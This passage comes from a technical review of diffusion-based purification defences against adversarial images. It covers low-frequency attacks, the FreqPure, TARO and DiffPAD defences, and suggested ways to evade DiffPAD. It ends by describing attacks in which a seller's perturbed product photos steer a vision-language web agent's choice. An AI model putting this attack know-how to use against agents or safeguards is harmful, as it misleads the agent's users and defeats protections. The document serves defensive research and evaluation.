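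Liu and colleagues also made the purifier more random by adding an extra noisy correction to the denoising. DiffPure's accuracy under the weaker PGD attack rose from 56% to 60%, while its clean accuracy fell from 89% to 85%. Combining this with ADDT raised accuracy under attack to 65%. They didn't test repeated submissions, where the extra randomness could easily make the purifier less robust.

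## Low-frequency perturbations and the TARO defence

Kassis and colleagues defeated majority voting with low-frequency perturbations, which vary smoothly across the image. Purifiers remove changes to individual pixels more easily than smooth ones because of the denoising step. Kassis and colleagues attribute this difference to the noise the purifier adds, but random noise is equally strong at every frequency.

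### Why smooth patterns survive

Any image is a sum of waves, from slow shifts in brightness to patterns that flip at every pixel. The power spectrum $P(k)$ is the average squared strength of the waves with frequency $k$. In photographs it falls steeply, roughly as $1/k^2$, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Random pixel noise has the same power $\sigma^2$ at every frequency. *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022) shows that the expected spectrum of a noised image is $P(k)+\sigma^2$. The noise is far weaker than the broad shapes in a photograph but stronger than the finest detail. A diffusion model therefore generates the broad shapes first, while the detail stays noisy for longer, as *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) describes.

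A denoiser has to estimate how much of each wave belongs to the picture. If images followed a Gaussian distribution, the best estimate would multiply each wave by

$$\frac{P(k)}{P(k)+\sigma^2}.$$

An attacker could perturb an 8 by 8 pixel patch, with values from −1 to 1, by adding either a checkerboard of +0.06 and −0.06 or a gradient that rises evenly from −0.092 at the left edge to +0.092 at the right. Both perturbations have an l2 length of 0.48. At $t^*=0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.34 relative to the image along either pattern, so it hides both equally well.

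The gradient is roughly half a wave across the patch, so its frequency is about an eleventh of the checkerboard's. Under the $1/k^2$ rule, photographs have about 128 times as much power at the gradient's frequency as at the checkerboard's. If the power is 1 for the gradient and 0.008 for the checkerboard, then with $\sigma^2=0.116$ the denoiser keeps $1/1.116$, or 90%, of the gradient but only $0.008/0.124$, or 6%, of the checkerboard. It removes most of the checkerboard because photographs rarely contain one, whereas the gradient looks like ordinary shading.

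Real score models are not linear filters, and purifiers do change low frequencies. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) found that GridPure, a diffusion purifier, significantly alters an image's low frequencies, while resizing mainly affects the high ones. But a purifier can alter low frequencies without removing the perturbation an attacker added there.

### DiffBreak's attack

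The gradient in the example peaks at 0.092, above the 0.063 that a budget of 8/255 allows on this scale. Kassis and colleagues dropped the pixel budget and adapted UnMarker, an attack that Kassis and Hengartner had designed to remove watermarks from images.

The attack relies on smoothing filters, which replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. It learns separate weights for every pixel, so it can smooth heavily where people are unlikely to notice. An ordinary filter, which uses the same weights everywhere, would blur the whole picture before it changed the label. To protect edges, the attack gives less weight to neighbours of a very different colour. It also changes pixel values directly before filtering, so each change spreads over the surrounding area.

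If $x'$ is the filtered image and $\ell$ is low when the classifier gets the purified image wrong, the attack minimizes

$$\ell(g(x'))+c\cdot\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')-0.05,\ 0\big).$$

LPIPS is a perceptual distance that compares the activations two images produce in a trained vision network, and it is meant to match human judgements of similarity. The penalty applies only when the distance exceeds 0.05, and the attack discards any result over that limit.

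The table compares this with AutoAttack, using majority votes over 128 purifications for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet. AutoAttack's budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Data and classifier | Purifier | AutoAttack | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 47.7% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | GDMP | 32.8% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | 29.7% | 0% |
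| ImageNet, DeiT-S | DiffPure | 32.8% | 0% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | GDMP | 32.8% | 0.4% |

Across all the classifiers tested, robust accuracy was 0% to 0.39% on ImageNet and 0% to 3.13% on CIFAR-10. Each test used 256 images, so no classifier classified more than one attacked image correctly on ImageNet or more than eight on CIFAR-10.

### Is a perceptual limit comparable to 8/255?

The two columns differ in both the shape of the perturbation and the limit on its size, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop comes from smoothness. Some of it probably comes from the looser limit. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, apparently also protected by DiffPure, kept 0.78% accuracy under the low-frequency attack. Lee and Kim had measured 58% for a similar combination at 8/255. The pixel-shifting attack StAdv, which has no pixel budget either, also defeated every system under majority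 voting. Holding the smooth attack to 8/255 or running an ordinary pixel attack under the LPIPS limit could separate the two effects, but Kassis and colleagues report neither test.

A result under LPIPS 0.05 therefore doesn't replace one under 8/255. But an attacker who only needs the image to look normal has no reason to stay within a pixel budget, so the low-frequency result may be closer to what a real system would face, provided the changes are in fact hard to see.

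The evidence that people would not notice the low-frequency changes is mostly indirect. The 0.05 LPIPS threshold comes from two earlier papers, one on fooling image-matching software and the other on UnMarker, by two of DiffBreak's three authors. Kassis and colleagues print six successful attack images for each of ten combinations of purifier and classifier, but they did not run a user study, and they chose LPIPS because calibrating another measure would have required one. LPIPS is itself a neural network, and an attack that optimizes against it may find changes that people notice but that barely raise the LPIPS score. They did reject StAdv on ImageNet because it visibly damaged the pictures. Its distortions were hard to see on CIFAR-10 because the images are so small and blurry, so the ImageNet examples are better evidence that the low-frequency changes are hard to notice.

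Others have since adopted smooth perturbations, and the adaptive attack in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) includes one on web-shop pages.

### Keeping the input's low frequencies

Some defences rely on the assumption that the low frequencies of an attacked image are mostly clean. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how attacks change the amplitude (strength) and phase (position of the crests) of the waves that make up an image. Both changed more at higher frequencies. *MANI-Pure* (2025), a later purifier, is based on a similar observation.

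The amplitude finding is weaker than it looks, because Pei and colleagues measured changes as a percentage of the original amplitude. Photographs have little power at high frequencies, so even a perturbation with equal energy at every frequency would produce larger percentage changes there. They also tested only AutoAttack and PGD, neither of which is designed to produce smooth perturbations.

Their purifier, FreqPure, adds two operations to every denoising step. It splits the network's current estimate of the clean image into waves of different frequencies. It then replaces the low-frequency amplitudes with those of the input, and keeps the low-frequency phases within a fixed range of the input's phases. The best settings on CIFAR-10 were cut-offs of 3 for amplitude and 2 for phase, and a phase range of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. With these settings, FreqPure copies 25 amplitudes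 and restricts nine phases among the 1,024 frequency components in each colour channel.

An attacker can use these components to bypass the denoiser. A wave that repeats twice across a CIFAR-10 image, about as slow as the gradient in the example, is among the waves whose amplitudes FreqPure copies. If the attacker strengthens a wave already in the picture without moving its crests, FreqPure restores that change at every step, whatever the score model predicts. Steering GDMP towards its input caused a similar problem. Twenty-five amplitudes per channel may be too few to change many labels, but a smooth attack can also use somewhat faster waves, which FreqPure denoises in the usual way. There is therefore little reason to expect FreqPure to resist DiffBreak's attack better than DiffPure does.

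Pei and colleagues did not test such an attack. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FreqPure kept 59% accuracy under PGD, 77% under AutoAttack and 89% under BPDA. The PGD and AutoAttack tests used approximate gradients computed through Lee and Kim's shortened purifier. The paper lists DiffPure at 56.84% under PGD, exactly ten points above the 46.84% that Lee and Kim reported, which may be a copying error. If so, FreqPure's advantage over DiffPure is about 13 points instead of 3.

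### TARO: optimizing over several noise levels

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, treat purification as a search for a probable image near the input, as LM does. LM and similar methods consult the diffusion model at one noise level per update. TARO combines several, taking the broad structure from high levels and the detail from low ones. The general objective is

$$\min_x\ \mathcal L_{\text{fid}}(x,x_{\text{adv}})-\lambda\int w(t)\,\log p_t(x)\,dt .$$

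The first term keeps $x$ close to the attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$. The second favours images that are probable at many noise levels $t$, each weighted by $w(t)$. A denoiser $D$ gives the score at each level, $\nabla\log p_\sigma(y)=(D(y,\sigma)-y)/\sigma^2$ for noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.

The basic version drops the first term and stays near the input only because it starts there and takes few steps. With two noise levels, each step works as follows:

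1. Add a little noise to the current image and denoise it in one network call, giving a fine estimate $u_f$.
2. Do the same with more noise, giving a coarse estimate $u_c$.
3. Compute the target $u_c+\gamma(u_f-u_c)$.
4. Move the image towards the target by reducing the squared distance to it.

On CIFAR-10, TARO takes 20 such steps with $\gamma=1.4$. If the coarse estimate of a pixel is 0.40 and the fine one is 0.50, the target is 0.54, which exaggerates the detail that the coarse estimate lost. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, clean accuracy fell to 82%, and with $\gamma$ at 3, accuracy under PGD fell to 56%.

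A hybrid version, TARO-2-AA, adds a second network, trained on adversarial perturbations, that checks whether the difference between the purified image and the input looks like an attack. This network comes from AAOpt, an earlier defence by the same two researchers, and makes the hybrid depend on the attacks used in training.

### How well the TARO tests hold up

Wesego and Rooshenas ran the TARO tests themselves, using a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. All three defences in the table had a clean accuracy between 89% and 93%.

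| Attack | Images per trial | TARO, two levels | TARO-2-AA | AAOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with EOT, 8/255 | 512 | 88.3% | 86.9% | 85.1% |
| BPDA with EOT, 8/255 | 512 | 88.9% | 92.5% | 91.4% |
| AutoAttack through the whole optimization | 128 | 71.1% | 87.5% | 85.5% |
| DiffBreak's low-frequency attack | 64 | not tested | 90.1% | 85.4% |
| Low-frequency images made against DiffPure | 64 | not tested | 94.7% | 93.2% |

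Under the low-frequency attack, a one-step denoiser and DiffPure-EDM, a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model, both kept 0%.

The PGD scores are probably too high, because that attack approximated the gradient with a single purification step. When AutoAttack differentiated through the whole optimization, basic TARO fell to 71%. It also scored only 69% under PGD with an l2 budget of 0.5. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that l2 perturbations are smoother or more spread out, and harder for TARO to correct. But an l2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by only about 2/255, so if their explanation is right, the attack at 8/255 should have found such perturbations too. Their explanation would also mean that basic TARO is weak against smooth changes, but only the hybrid was tested against DiffBreak's attack.

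The gradient of a purifier of this kind is easy to get wrong. If each step is $z_{k+1}=z_k-\eta\nabla\ell(z_k)$, its derivative is $I-\eta\nabla^2\ell(z_k)$. Software that treats the inner gradient as a constant drops the second term, so the derivative becomes the identity and the attack reduces to BPDA. Wesego and Rooshenas demonstrate this on CLIPure, another optimization-based purifier. The reported robust accuracies of its two versions, 91% and 88%, both fell to 0% when the attack included the second term.

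They adapted DiffBreak's attack by running it against the purifier and classifier together for 100 steps, averaging 20 random runs per step. Kassis and colleagues had averaged 128 on CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't specify whether the gradients in this test passed through all 20 purification steps or used the one-step approximation. Three trials of 64 images are too few to show that the hybrid beats AAOpt, whose score varied by 4.4 points between trials.

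The 90% score is surprisingly close to the hybrid's clean accuracy, given that the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to zero. TARO's denoisers, like others, should favour smooth patterns, so if the protection is real, the perturbation network probably provides much of it. AAOpt's 85% fits this explanation, since AAOpt has the same network but uses one noise level at a time. But a weak attack would explain both scores equally well. The images in the last row of the table were not designed to fool TARO, so they can't show which explanation is right.

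TARO runs quickly. Five steps of the hybrid on a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images took 1.45 seconds on an A100 processor, or about 0.01 seconds per image. The main experiments used 20 steps and combined 20 purifications for each prediction, which would take about 0.9 seconds per image if time scales proportionally. No other group seems to have published a test of TARO yet. The most useful test would run the low-frequency attack on both versions, computing gradients through every step and using 128 random runs.

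## DiffPAD: finding and repainting adversarial patches

Nie and colleagues designed DiffPure for perturbations that change every pixel slightly. An adversarial patch can change one small region by any amount, and noise weak enough to leave the picture recognizable can't hide it. *DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a diffusion model to find the patch and then paint new content over it.

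### Why noise leaves the patch in place

On a scale from −1 to 1, a patch can change a value by up to 2, about 32 times as much as a budget of 8/255 allows. Suppose a patch covers 5% of a 256-by-256-pixel image and typically changes values by 0.8. Its l2 length is then $0.8\times\sqrt{9830}\approx79$. At $t^*=0.1$, DiffPure's noise has a standard deviation of 0.34 in any one direction, relative to the image, so the patch is about 230 standard deviations long, compared with ten for a full-budget perturbation on CIFAR-10. At $t^*=0.5$, the patch is still 23 standard deviations long. Reducing this to one would take a $t^*$ of about 0.93, where the image has a weight of only 1%.

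Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) observed this conflict in *DIFFender*. At noise levels of 0.15 and 0.5, the patch remained after denoising, while at 0.7 and 0.9 the rest of the scene lost its structure. They also attacked DiffPure with two kinds of patch, both optimized with BPDA, on images that an Inception-V3 classifier had classified correctly without a purifier. Accuracy was 11% and 15% with the patches, and 65% without them.

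### SAC, Jedi and DIFFender

Most patch defences that process the input first locate the patch and then mask it or fill it in, as *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes. They differ mainly in how they locate the patch.

SAC, from 2022, trains a segmentation network on attacked images to mark every pixel that belongs to a patch. Jedi, from 2023, looks for regions with high entropy, where pixel values are unusually unpredictable, and uses an autoencoder to complete the patch's outline. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), Jedi's developers reported that it detected 90% of patches on average and undid up to 94% of successful attacks.

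DIFFender was the first patch defence built on a diffusion model. Kang and colleagues noticed that at a noise level of about 0.5, a patch came out differently each time they denoised the image, while its surroundings hardly varied. They suggest that the model's training data contained nothing like a patch, so the model doesn't reconstruct that region consistently. Wei, Kang and colleagues later named this effect "Adversarial Anomaly Perception" in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) and extended the defence to infrared images.

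To use the effect, DIFFender adds noise up to a level of 0.5 and predicts the clean image in a single network call, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt. It averages the difference between the two predictions over three repetitions, applies a threshold to the average to get a mask, and enlarges the mask slightly to reach past the patch's edge. Stable Diffusion then repaints the masked region with a second prompt, such as "clean".

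Kang and colleagues tuned the prompts by replacing the words in each one with 16 learned vectors. They trained these vectors on eight images attacked with AdvP, the sticker method of Brown and colleagues. Tuning raised accuracy from 78% to 88% under AdvP, but only from 68% to 72% under LaVAN, a related attack that was not in the tuning set.

### DiffPAD step by step

DiffPAD needs no prompts and no tuning of the network. It uses an existing diffusion model and works as follows:

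1. Shrink the image to a quarter of its width and height.
2. Restore it to full size with the diffusion model, in 20 network calls.
3. Compute the difference between the restored image and the original at every pixel.
4. Set a threshold $\tau$ from the mean restoration error, and count the pixels whose difference exceeds it. This count is the estimated area of the patch.
5. Slide a square window of that area over the difference image, and choose the position with the most pixels above a second, fixed threshold of 9.
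6. Mask the window and repaint it with the same diffusion model, in another 20 calls.

Shrinking the image merges each block of 16 pixels into roughly one. This destroys the fine pattern of a typical patch, and the diffusion model replaces it with more natural-looking detail, so the restored patch differs strongly from the original. Smooth parts of a photograph change little.

The restoration has to respect what is left of the input. At each denoising step, the network guesses the finished image $\hat x_0$, and DiffPAD replaces this guess with a compromise:

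$$\tilde x_0=\arg\min_x\ \|\mathcal H(x)-y\|^2+\eta_t\|x-\hat x_0\|^2,\qquad \eta_t=\frac{\bar\alpha_t\,\sigma^2}{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the operation that degraded the image and $y$ is the degraded image. The first term asks that $x$, once degraded in the same way, should match $y$. The second keeps $x$ close to the network's guess. This is conditional diffusion restoration, and it works for any $\mathcal H$ for which someone can solve the minimization. When $\mathcal H$ shrinks the image, there is an exact solution that uses Fourier transforms. When $\mathcal H$ blanks out a masked region, the solution is simple enough to work out pixel by pixel:

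$$\tilde x_0=\frac{M\odot y+\eta_t\,\hat x_0}{M+\eta_t},$$

where $M$ is 0 inside the mask and 1 outside it. Inside, the formula reduces to $\hat x_0$, so the diffusion model paints freely. Outside, it is a weighted average in which the input has a weight of 1 and the guess has a weight of $\eta_t$. Fu and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.001, so halfway through the denoising, when $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, $\eta_t$ is one millionth. DiffPAD therefore copies everything outside the mask almost exactly, including any part of the patch that the window has missed.

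The threshold in step 4 is

$$\tau=\mu\cdot\mathrm{MSE}+\nu,\qquad \mu=0.066,\quad \nu=14.90,$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the restored image and the original. These settings only make sense for pixel values from 0 to 255. With an error of 200, for example, the threshold is about 28 levels. If the error is below 62, DiffPAD treats the image as clean and skips the repainting.

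### The theorem behind the threshold

Fu and colleagues motivate this rule with a theorem adapted from the distance bound that Nie and colleagues proved for DiffPure. If $x^a$ is the image with the patch and $\hat x^a$ is the same image after diffusion, then with a probability of at least $1-\xi$,

$$\|\hat x^a-x^a\|\le 2\varepsilon|A|+\gamma\,C_\epsilon+\sqrt{e^{\gamma}-1}\;C_\xi .$$

$|A|$ is the number of pixels in the patch, $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to any of them, and $\gamma$ is the total amount of noise. Only the first term depends on the patch, and it grows in proportion to the patch's area.

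The right-hand side is only an upper limit, and the real error may be far below it. If the diffusion model reproduced a patch perfectly, the error inside the patch would be zero, whatever the patch's size. The limit is also loose. With the standard noise schedule and a 256-pixel image, the last term alone is about a hundred times the largest possible distance between two images. The limit's proportionality to patch area also comes from a loose step in the proof. If $|A|$ pixels each change by $\varepsilon$, the l2 length of the change is $\varepsilon\sqrt{|A|}$, which grows with the patch's width rather than its area. The proof also covers ordinary noising and denoising of the patched image, whereas DiffPAD restores a shrunken copy.

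The linear rule comes from a fit to measurements. Fu and colleagues used AdvP and LaVAN to make patches covering 3%, 5% and 7% of an image, with 25 examples per attack, for both the convolutional network ConvNeXt and the vision transformer Swin-V2. For each example they searched for the threshold that gave the most accurate area, and these thresholds rose roughly linearly with the restoration error.

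This relates error to the threshold, whereas the theorem relates it to area. One plausible reason is that grass, fur and other fine textures also change when the image is shrunk and restored, and a higher threshold keeps them from being counted. The fit covers two attacks that produce noisy, high-contrast patches, so it may not hold for smooth or faint ones.

### How precisely the window has to fit

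Fu and colleagues measured how well the window matched the patch by dividing the area of their overlap by the total area they cover. This ratio averaged between 80% and 87% for every combination of classifier, attack and patch size.

A patch that covers 5% of a 256-pixel image is about 57 pixels wide. If the window is the right size but sits 4.6 pixels too far to one side, the score is $(57.2-4.6)/(57.2+4.6)$, or 85%. The strip left visible is 8% of the patch and 0.4% of the image. It is probably harmless, because the attacker optimized the patch as a whole and the strip is much smaller than the 2% patch with which LaVAN can fool a classifier.

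Different outcomes can produce the same score. A window 62 pixels wide, centred on the patch, also scores 85% but hides all of it, while one of 53 pixels leaves 15% exposed. An average of 85% could also mean that 94% of the windows score 90% and the rest miss the patch entirely. A defender could guard against small misses by adding a margin, as DIFFender does. Five extra pixels on each side would increase the masked area from 5% to about 7% of the image.

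### Results on patches made for the bare classifier

For the main comparison, Fu and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and computed the patches against the classifier alone. GDPA, the third attack, also optimizes the patch's position.

| Defence | ConvNeXt, clean | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA | Swin-V2, clean | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 77.1% | 83.4% | 0.5% | 0% | 75.7% |
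| JPEG | 77.3% | 74.9% | 73.9% | 76.0% | 77.0% | 74.9% | 74.3% | 75.8% |
| DiffPure | 76.4% | 74.3% | 74.5% | 75.6% | 76.9% | 75.7% | 75.3% | 76.3% |
| SAC | 80.6% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 79.4% | 81.5% | 81.1% | 80.8% | 79.6% |
| Jedi | 82.2% | 80.3% | 80.8% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 79.5% | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| DiffPAD | 82.3% | 82.3% | 82.2% | 80.4% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 81.4% | 80.1% |

DiffPAD had the highest accuracy in every column with a defence, but its lead over the next best was at most 2 points, or 20 images. More surprisingly, JPEG and DiffPure brought accuracy back to within about 3 points of their own clean accuracy, though neither removes the patch. These patches evidently depended on fine detail that even JPEG disturbs, so the test can't show which defence would stop a sturdier patch. The GDPA attack had little effect even without a defence.

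In the ablations, finding the patch seemed to matter much more than repainting it. When DiffPAD restored the whole shrunken image without locating the patch, accuracy under AdvP and LaVAN was 70% to 73%, below JPEG's. When it masked the patch and left the region blank, accuracy was 80% to 82%. Repainting the region raised accuracy by about 2 points with ConvNeXt. With Swin-V2, it raised accuracy by 1 point under AdvP and lowered it by 0.7 points under LaVAN.

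Repainting makes the pictures look better. Fu and colleagues measured this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by about 6 decibels each time the average pixel error halves. Images with a patch scored 21 to 22 decibels against the originals. DiffPAD raised this to between 26 and 28, compared with 23 for Jedi and about 19.5 for SAC, which only blocks out the region. The new content still doesn't recover what was there. If a patch covers 5% of the image and all the error lies inside it, a score of 26.4 decibels means the repainted values are typically off by about a fifth of the full range.

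DiffPAD took 2.5 seconds per image, compared with 8.6 for DiffPure and 0.3 for SAC and Jedi.

### The adaptive test

Fu and colleagues also let the attacker account for the defence, using 512 images that Inception-V3 had classified correctly. Accuracy without a defence is therefore 100%, and the scores aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

| Defence | Clean | AdvP with BPDA | LaVAN with BPDA |
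|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 8.2% |
| JPEG | 48.8% | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| DiffPure | 65.2% | 10.5% | 15.2% |
| Jedi | 92.2% | 67.6% | 20.3% |
| SAC | 92.8% | 84.2% | 65.2% |
| DIFFender | 91.4% | 88.3% | 71.9% |
| DiffPAD | 94.1% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Only the last row comes from their own experiments. They copied the others from the DIFFender paper, which used a different set of 512 images, so the 1.7-point lead over DIFFender under AdvP is well within the margin of error.

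The attacks also differed. Kang and colleagues attacked DIFFender with BPDA, using EOT to average over its random runs and a stand-in to pass gradients through its thresholding step. Fu and colleagues attacked DiffPAD with 100 steps of BPDA, using the identity as the stand-in for the whole defense. Some of DiffPAD's 16-point lead under LaVAN may therefore come from a weaker attack.

BPDA is a poor fit for diffusion purifiers, and the identity is an especially poor approximation of DiffPAD. Once the window covers the patch, the diffusion model repaints the region from its surroundings, so the patch's pixels no longer affect the result. Using the identity means treating those pixels as if they reached the classifier unchanged. The attack then keeps improving a pattern that would fool the classifier if it were still there, and gets no information about how to make the window miss the patch.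 DiffPAD's 90.0% and 88.3% mostly confirm that it can find patches that weren't optimized to evade detection.

### Faint patches that DiffPAD misses

*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) tested patches that are hard to see. Zhang also helped develop DiffPAD. The attack starts from the original pixels and looks for a place where the classifier is sensitive but the picture is busy enough to hide changes from people. It then optimizes the pixels so that the classifier predicts a chosen class, with a penalty for changes in areas where people would notice them. Each update shifts red, green and blue by the same amount to keep the colours from drifting. In a user study, 28 participants picked out the altered image only 4% of the time.

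Dutta and Zhang made the patches on an undefended ResNet-50 and then ran them through several defences. The table gives the share of images that the classifier still labelled "toaster" afterwards. Masked PGD is PGD confined to the patch area, with a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | SAC | Jedi | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvP | 2.7% | 46.8% | 35.5% | 33.2% |
| LaVAN | 3.8% | 50.9% | 53.2% | 39.8% |
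| GDPA | 7.4% | 67.1% | 57.0% | 52.1% |
| Masked PGD | 11.6% | 68.2% | 95.7% | 92.1% |
| IAP | 100% | 78.6% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

None of these attacks were designed to account for any defence. Masked PGD, which requires no new ideas, still got past DiffPAD 92% of the time.

DiffPAD's settings suggest why. Completely removing a masked PGD perturbation would change no value by more than 16 levels. The threshold for estimating the area is at least 19 levels, because DiffPAD repaints only images with a mean squared error of at least 62, so the perturbation is too faint to be counted by itself. It covers 14% of the image, so it can add only about 36 to the mean squared error. On a smooth photograph the total could stay below 62, and DiffPAD would then return the image unchanged.

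Visible patches were also more effective here than in the original paper's main comparison, although the attackers ignored the defence in both. In that comparison, DiffPAD's accuracy under attack was never more than 2 points below its clean accuracy. The patches here covered 14% of the image and were twice as large as the largest that Fu and colleagues used to fit the threshold, which may explain part of the difference.

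Faint patches are too inconspicuous for a method that detects foreign objects, but they resemble the small perturbations that DiffPure targets. A defender could run both DiffPAD and DiffPure, although each would reduce clean accuracy somewhat, and the adaptive attacks on DiffPure would still apply. Dutta and Zhang did not test DiffPure.

### What an attack on DiffPAD itself would target

An attacker who knew how DiffPAD works could exploit each of its stages, though nobody seems to have published such an attack yet. The most direct target is the restoration error. A patch that varies smoothly survives the shrinking, and the diffusion model has to reproduce it because the restored image must match the shrunken copy. This would leave the attacker less freedom, since a 57-pixel patch shrunk to a quarter of its width has about 600 values to choose instead of nearly 10,000. But Brown and colleagues'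 sticker worked at many sizes and rotations, so patches don't always need fine detail.

The area estimate is another weak point. Suppose only a 30-by-30-pixel square in the middle of the patch is noisy and the rest is smooth. DiffPAD would count about 900 pixels, so its window would cover just over a quarter of the patch. The inpainting formula would copy the rest of the patch back into the image almost exactly. The noisy square doesn't have to fool the classifier, since it can serve as a decoy.

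DiffPAD also assumes a single patch that fits in a square. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give adversarial eyeglasses as an example of a shape that the method might not suit. A strip 20 pixels high and 164 wide has about the same area as a 57-pixel square, but a 57-pixel window can cover only 35% of it. With two separate patches, the window would have enough area for both but could still cover only one.

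Counting pixels and choosing a window have no useful derivative, so the attacker would replace them with smooth approximations or penalize the restoration error inside the patch. Penalizing the error requires a gradient through 20 network calls, which checkpointing makes feasible.

*DisPatch* (2025) tested a similar idea on another diffusion-based defence, which protects object detectors. The attack added a loss term that rewarded a patch for keeping its pattern when the diffusion model regenerated the image. As this term's weight grew, the defence detected fewer patches, but the patches also did less damage. At a weight of 0.5, an undefended detector already scored 0.76 out of 1, and the attack did not get past the defence. *SpaNN* (2025), a method for detecting several patches at once, found the same trade-off. A patch designed to evade SpaNN was less effective, though it also reduced Jedi's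 detection rate far below the rate *Jedi* had reported for adaptive attacks. Dutta and Zhang's faint patches largely avoided this trade-off, but they covered more of the image than most patches do.

### Patch defences in 2025 and 2026

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They tested 11 defences, not including DiffPAD, against 94 patches designed mainly to hide people from object detectors. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed people and false detections. The mean score was 31 without a defence, 56 with DIFFender, 59 with Jedi and 61 with SAC. The best defences, NutNet and PAD, reached 77 and 76.

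Precise localization did not guarantee good protection. NAPGuard, a trained patch detector, matched the patches' outlines best, but NutNet stopped more attacks although its overlap was only average. DiffPAD's localization scores of 80% to 87% therefore don't show by themselves that it protects well. Zheng and colleagues also found that filling the detected region with black usually worked well, which agrees with DiffPAD's ablation.

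Under adaptive attacks, SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD, DIFFender and Jedi held up better. Zheng and colleagues think Jedi held up because low-entropy patches are also weaker. They attribute the other two results to the difficulty of optimizing through PAD's large segmentation network and DIFFender's random diffusion model. Athalye and colleagues found that weak gradients made defences look robust under those conditions, so better attacks may lower these scores. Adding a second or third patch reduced most scores by only a few points. DiffPAD would probably lose more because it uses a single window.

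Several newer methods target patches that earlier ones overlook. *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues) presents APEX, which addresses patches that are tiny, irregular or similar to the background and needs no training on patches. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on harmless regions that defences mistake for patches, and attributes these errors to a lack of semantic understanding. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) describes a retrieval-based detector and reports that traces of the patch often remained after SAC and DIFFender. The detector itself struggled when a patch blended into a noisy background.

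Patches also threaten robots that act on camera images. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, defended OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In simulation, the arm completed 69% of its tasks without a patch and none with a patch in view. RECLAIM looks for regions that hold the model's attention but don't show the arm or gripper. It tries several local edits, such as blurring or inpainting, and favors those that draw attention away from the region and make the model more certain of its next action. This raised the success rate to 53%, compared with 41% for PAD. On the half of the tasks where Zhu and colleagues also ran APEX, RECLAIM succeeded 68% of the time and APEX 48%.

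RECLAIM lowered the success rate by 8 or 9 points when the patch in view was harmless, either a plain grey square or a patch with the attack's pixels shuffled. The attackers in these tests also made their patches in advance, without considering the defence. An adaptive attacker would try to keep the model's attention off the patch, which may be feasible. In about 70% of the images that Dutta and Zhang attacked, the classifier's point of strongest attention lay outside the patch.

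## Purifiers in front of web agents: the 2026 AgenticPure study

A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and answers in text. Developers turn such models into web agents by feeding them screenshots and letting them choose what to click. Anyone who supplies an image for the page, such as a seller on a shopping site, can try to steer that choice. Earlier studies had defended such agents with JPEG compression, blurring and random noise, but not with diffusion purifiers. Lin, Guo and colleagues compared diffusion purifiers with these defenses in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), using a test procedure they call AgenticPure.

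### The shop page and the attacker

The agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, and has two tasks. In the first, it is given a shop page of 960 by 540 pixels and has to choose the requested product from five cards. Each card shows a 176-by-176-pixel ImageNet photo above a product number, a price and a rating. In the second, from the TextVQA benchmark, the agent answers a question about text in a photograph. The shop pages are artificial, and the agent makes one decision per page, whereas a real agent clicks through many pages.

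On a shop page, the attacker alters the photo on one wrong card so that the agent picks that card. The attack has a budget of 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range, so the changes are easy to see. This is realistic for a seller, whose photo only has to pass as a photo of the product. Two annotators recognized the products in 200 perturbed photos at least as well as in 100 clean ones. On TextVQA, the attacker may alter the whole photograph within a budget of 8/255 and only needs to make the answer wrong.

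The main tests use grey-box attacks, which are designed without taking the purifier into account. The attacks must still work if the website shrinks and recompresses the photo. Lin and colleagues therefore prepared eight perturbations per page. Five were smooth, and three were "web-hardened", meaning that the attack optimized them while the photo passed through random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur.

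To imitate a website's image processing, the AgenticPure study halved the photo's size, compressed it at JPEG quality 75 and enlarged it again. Without a defence, this treatment cut the number of pages on which the smooth perturbations fooled the agent from 41 of 60 to 2. For the web-hardened perturbations, the number fell only from 37 to 31.

### Three purifiers that adjust the noise to the image

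DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every part of every image. Lin and colleagues mainly tested three newer purifiers that are designed to add only as much noise as each image needs.

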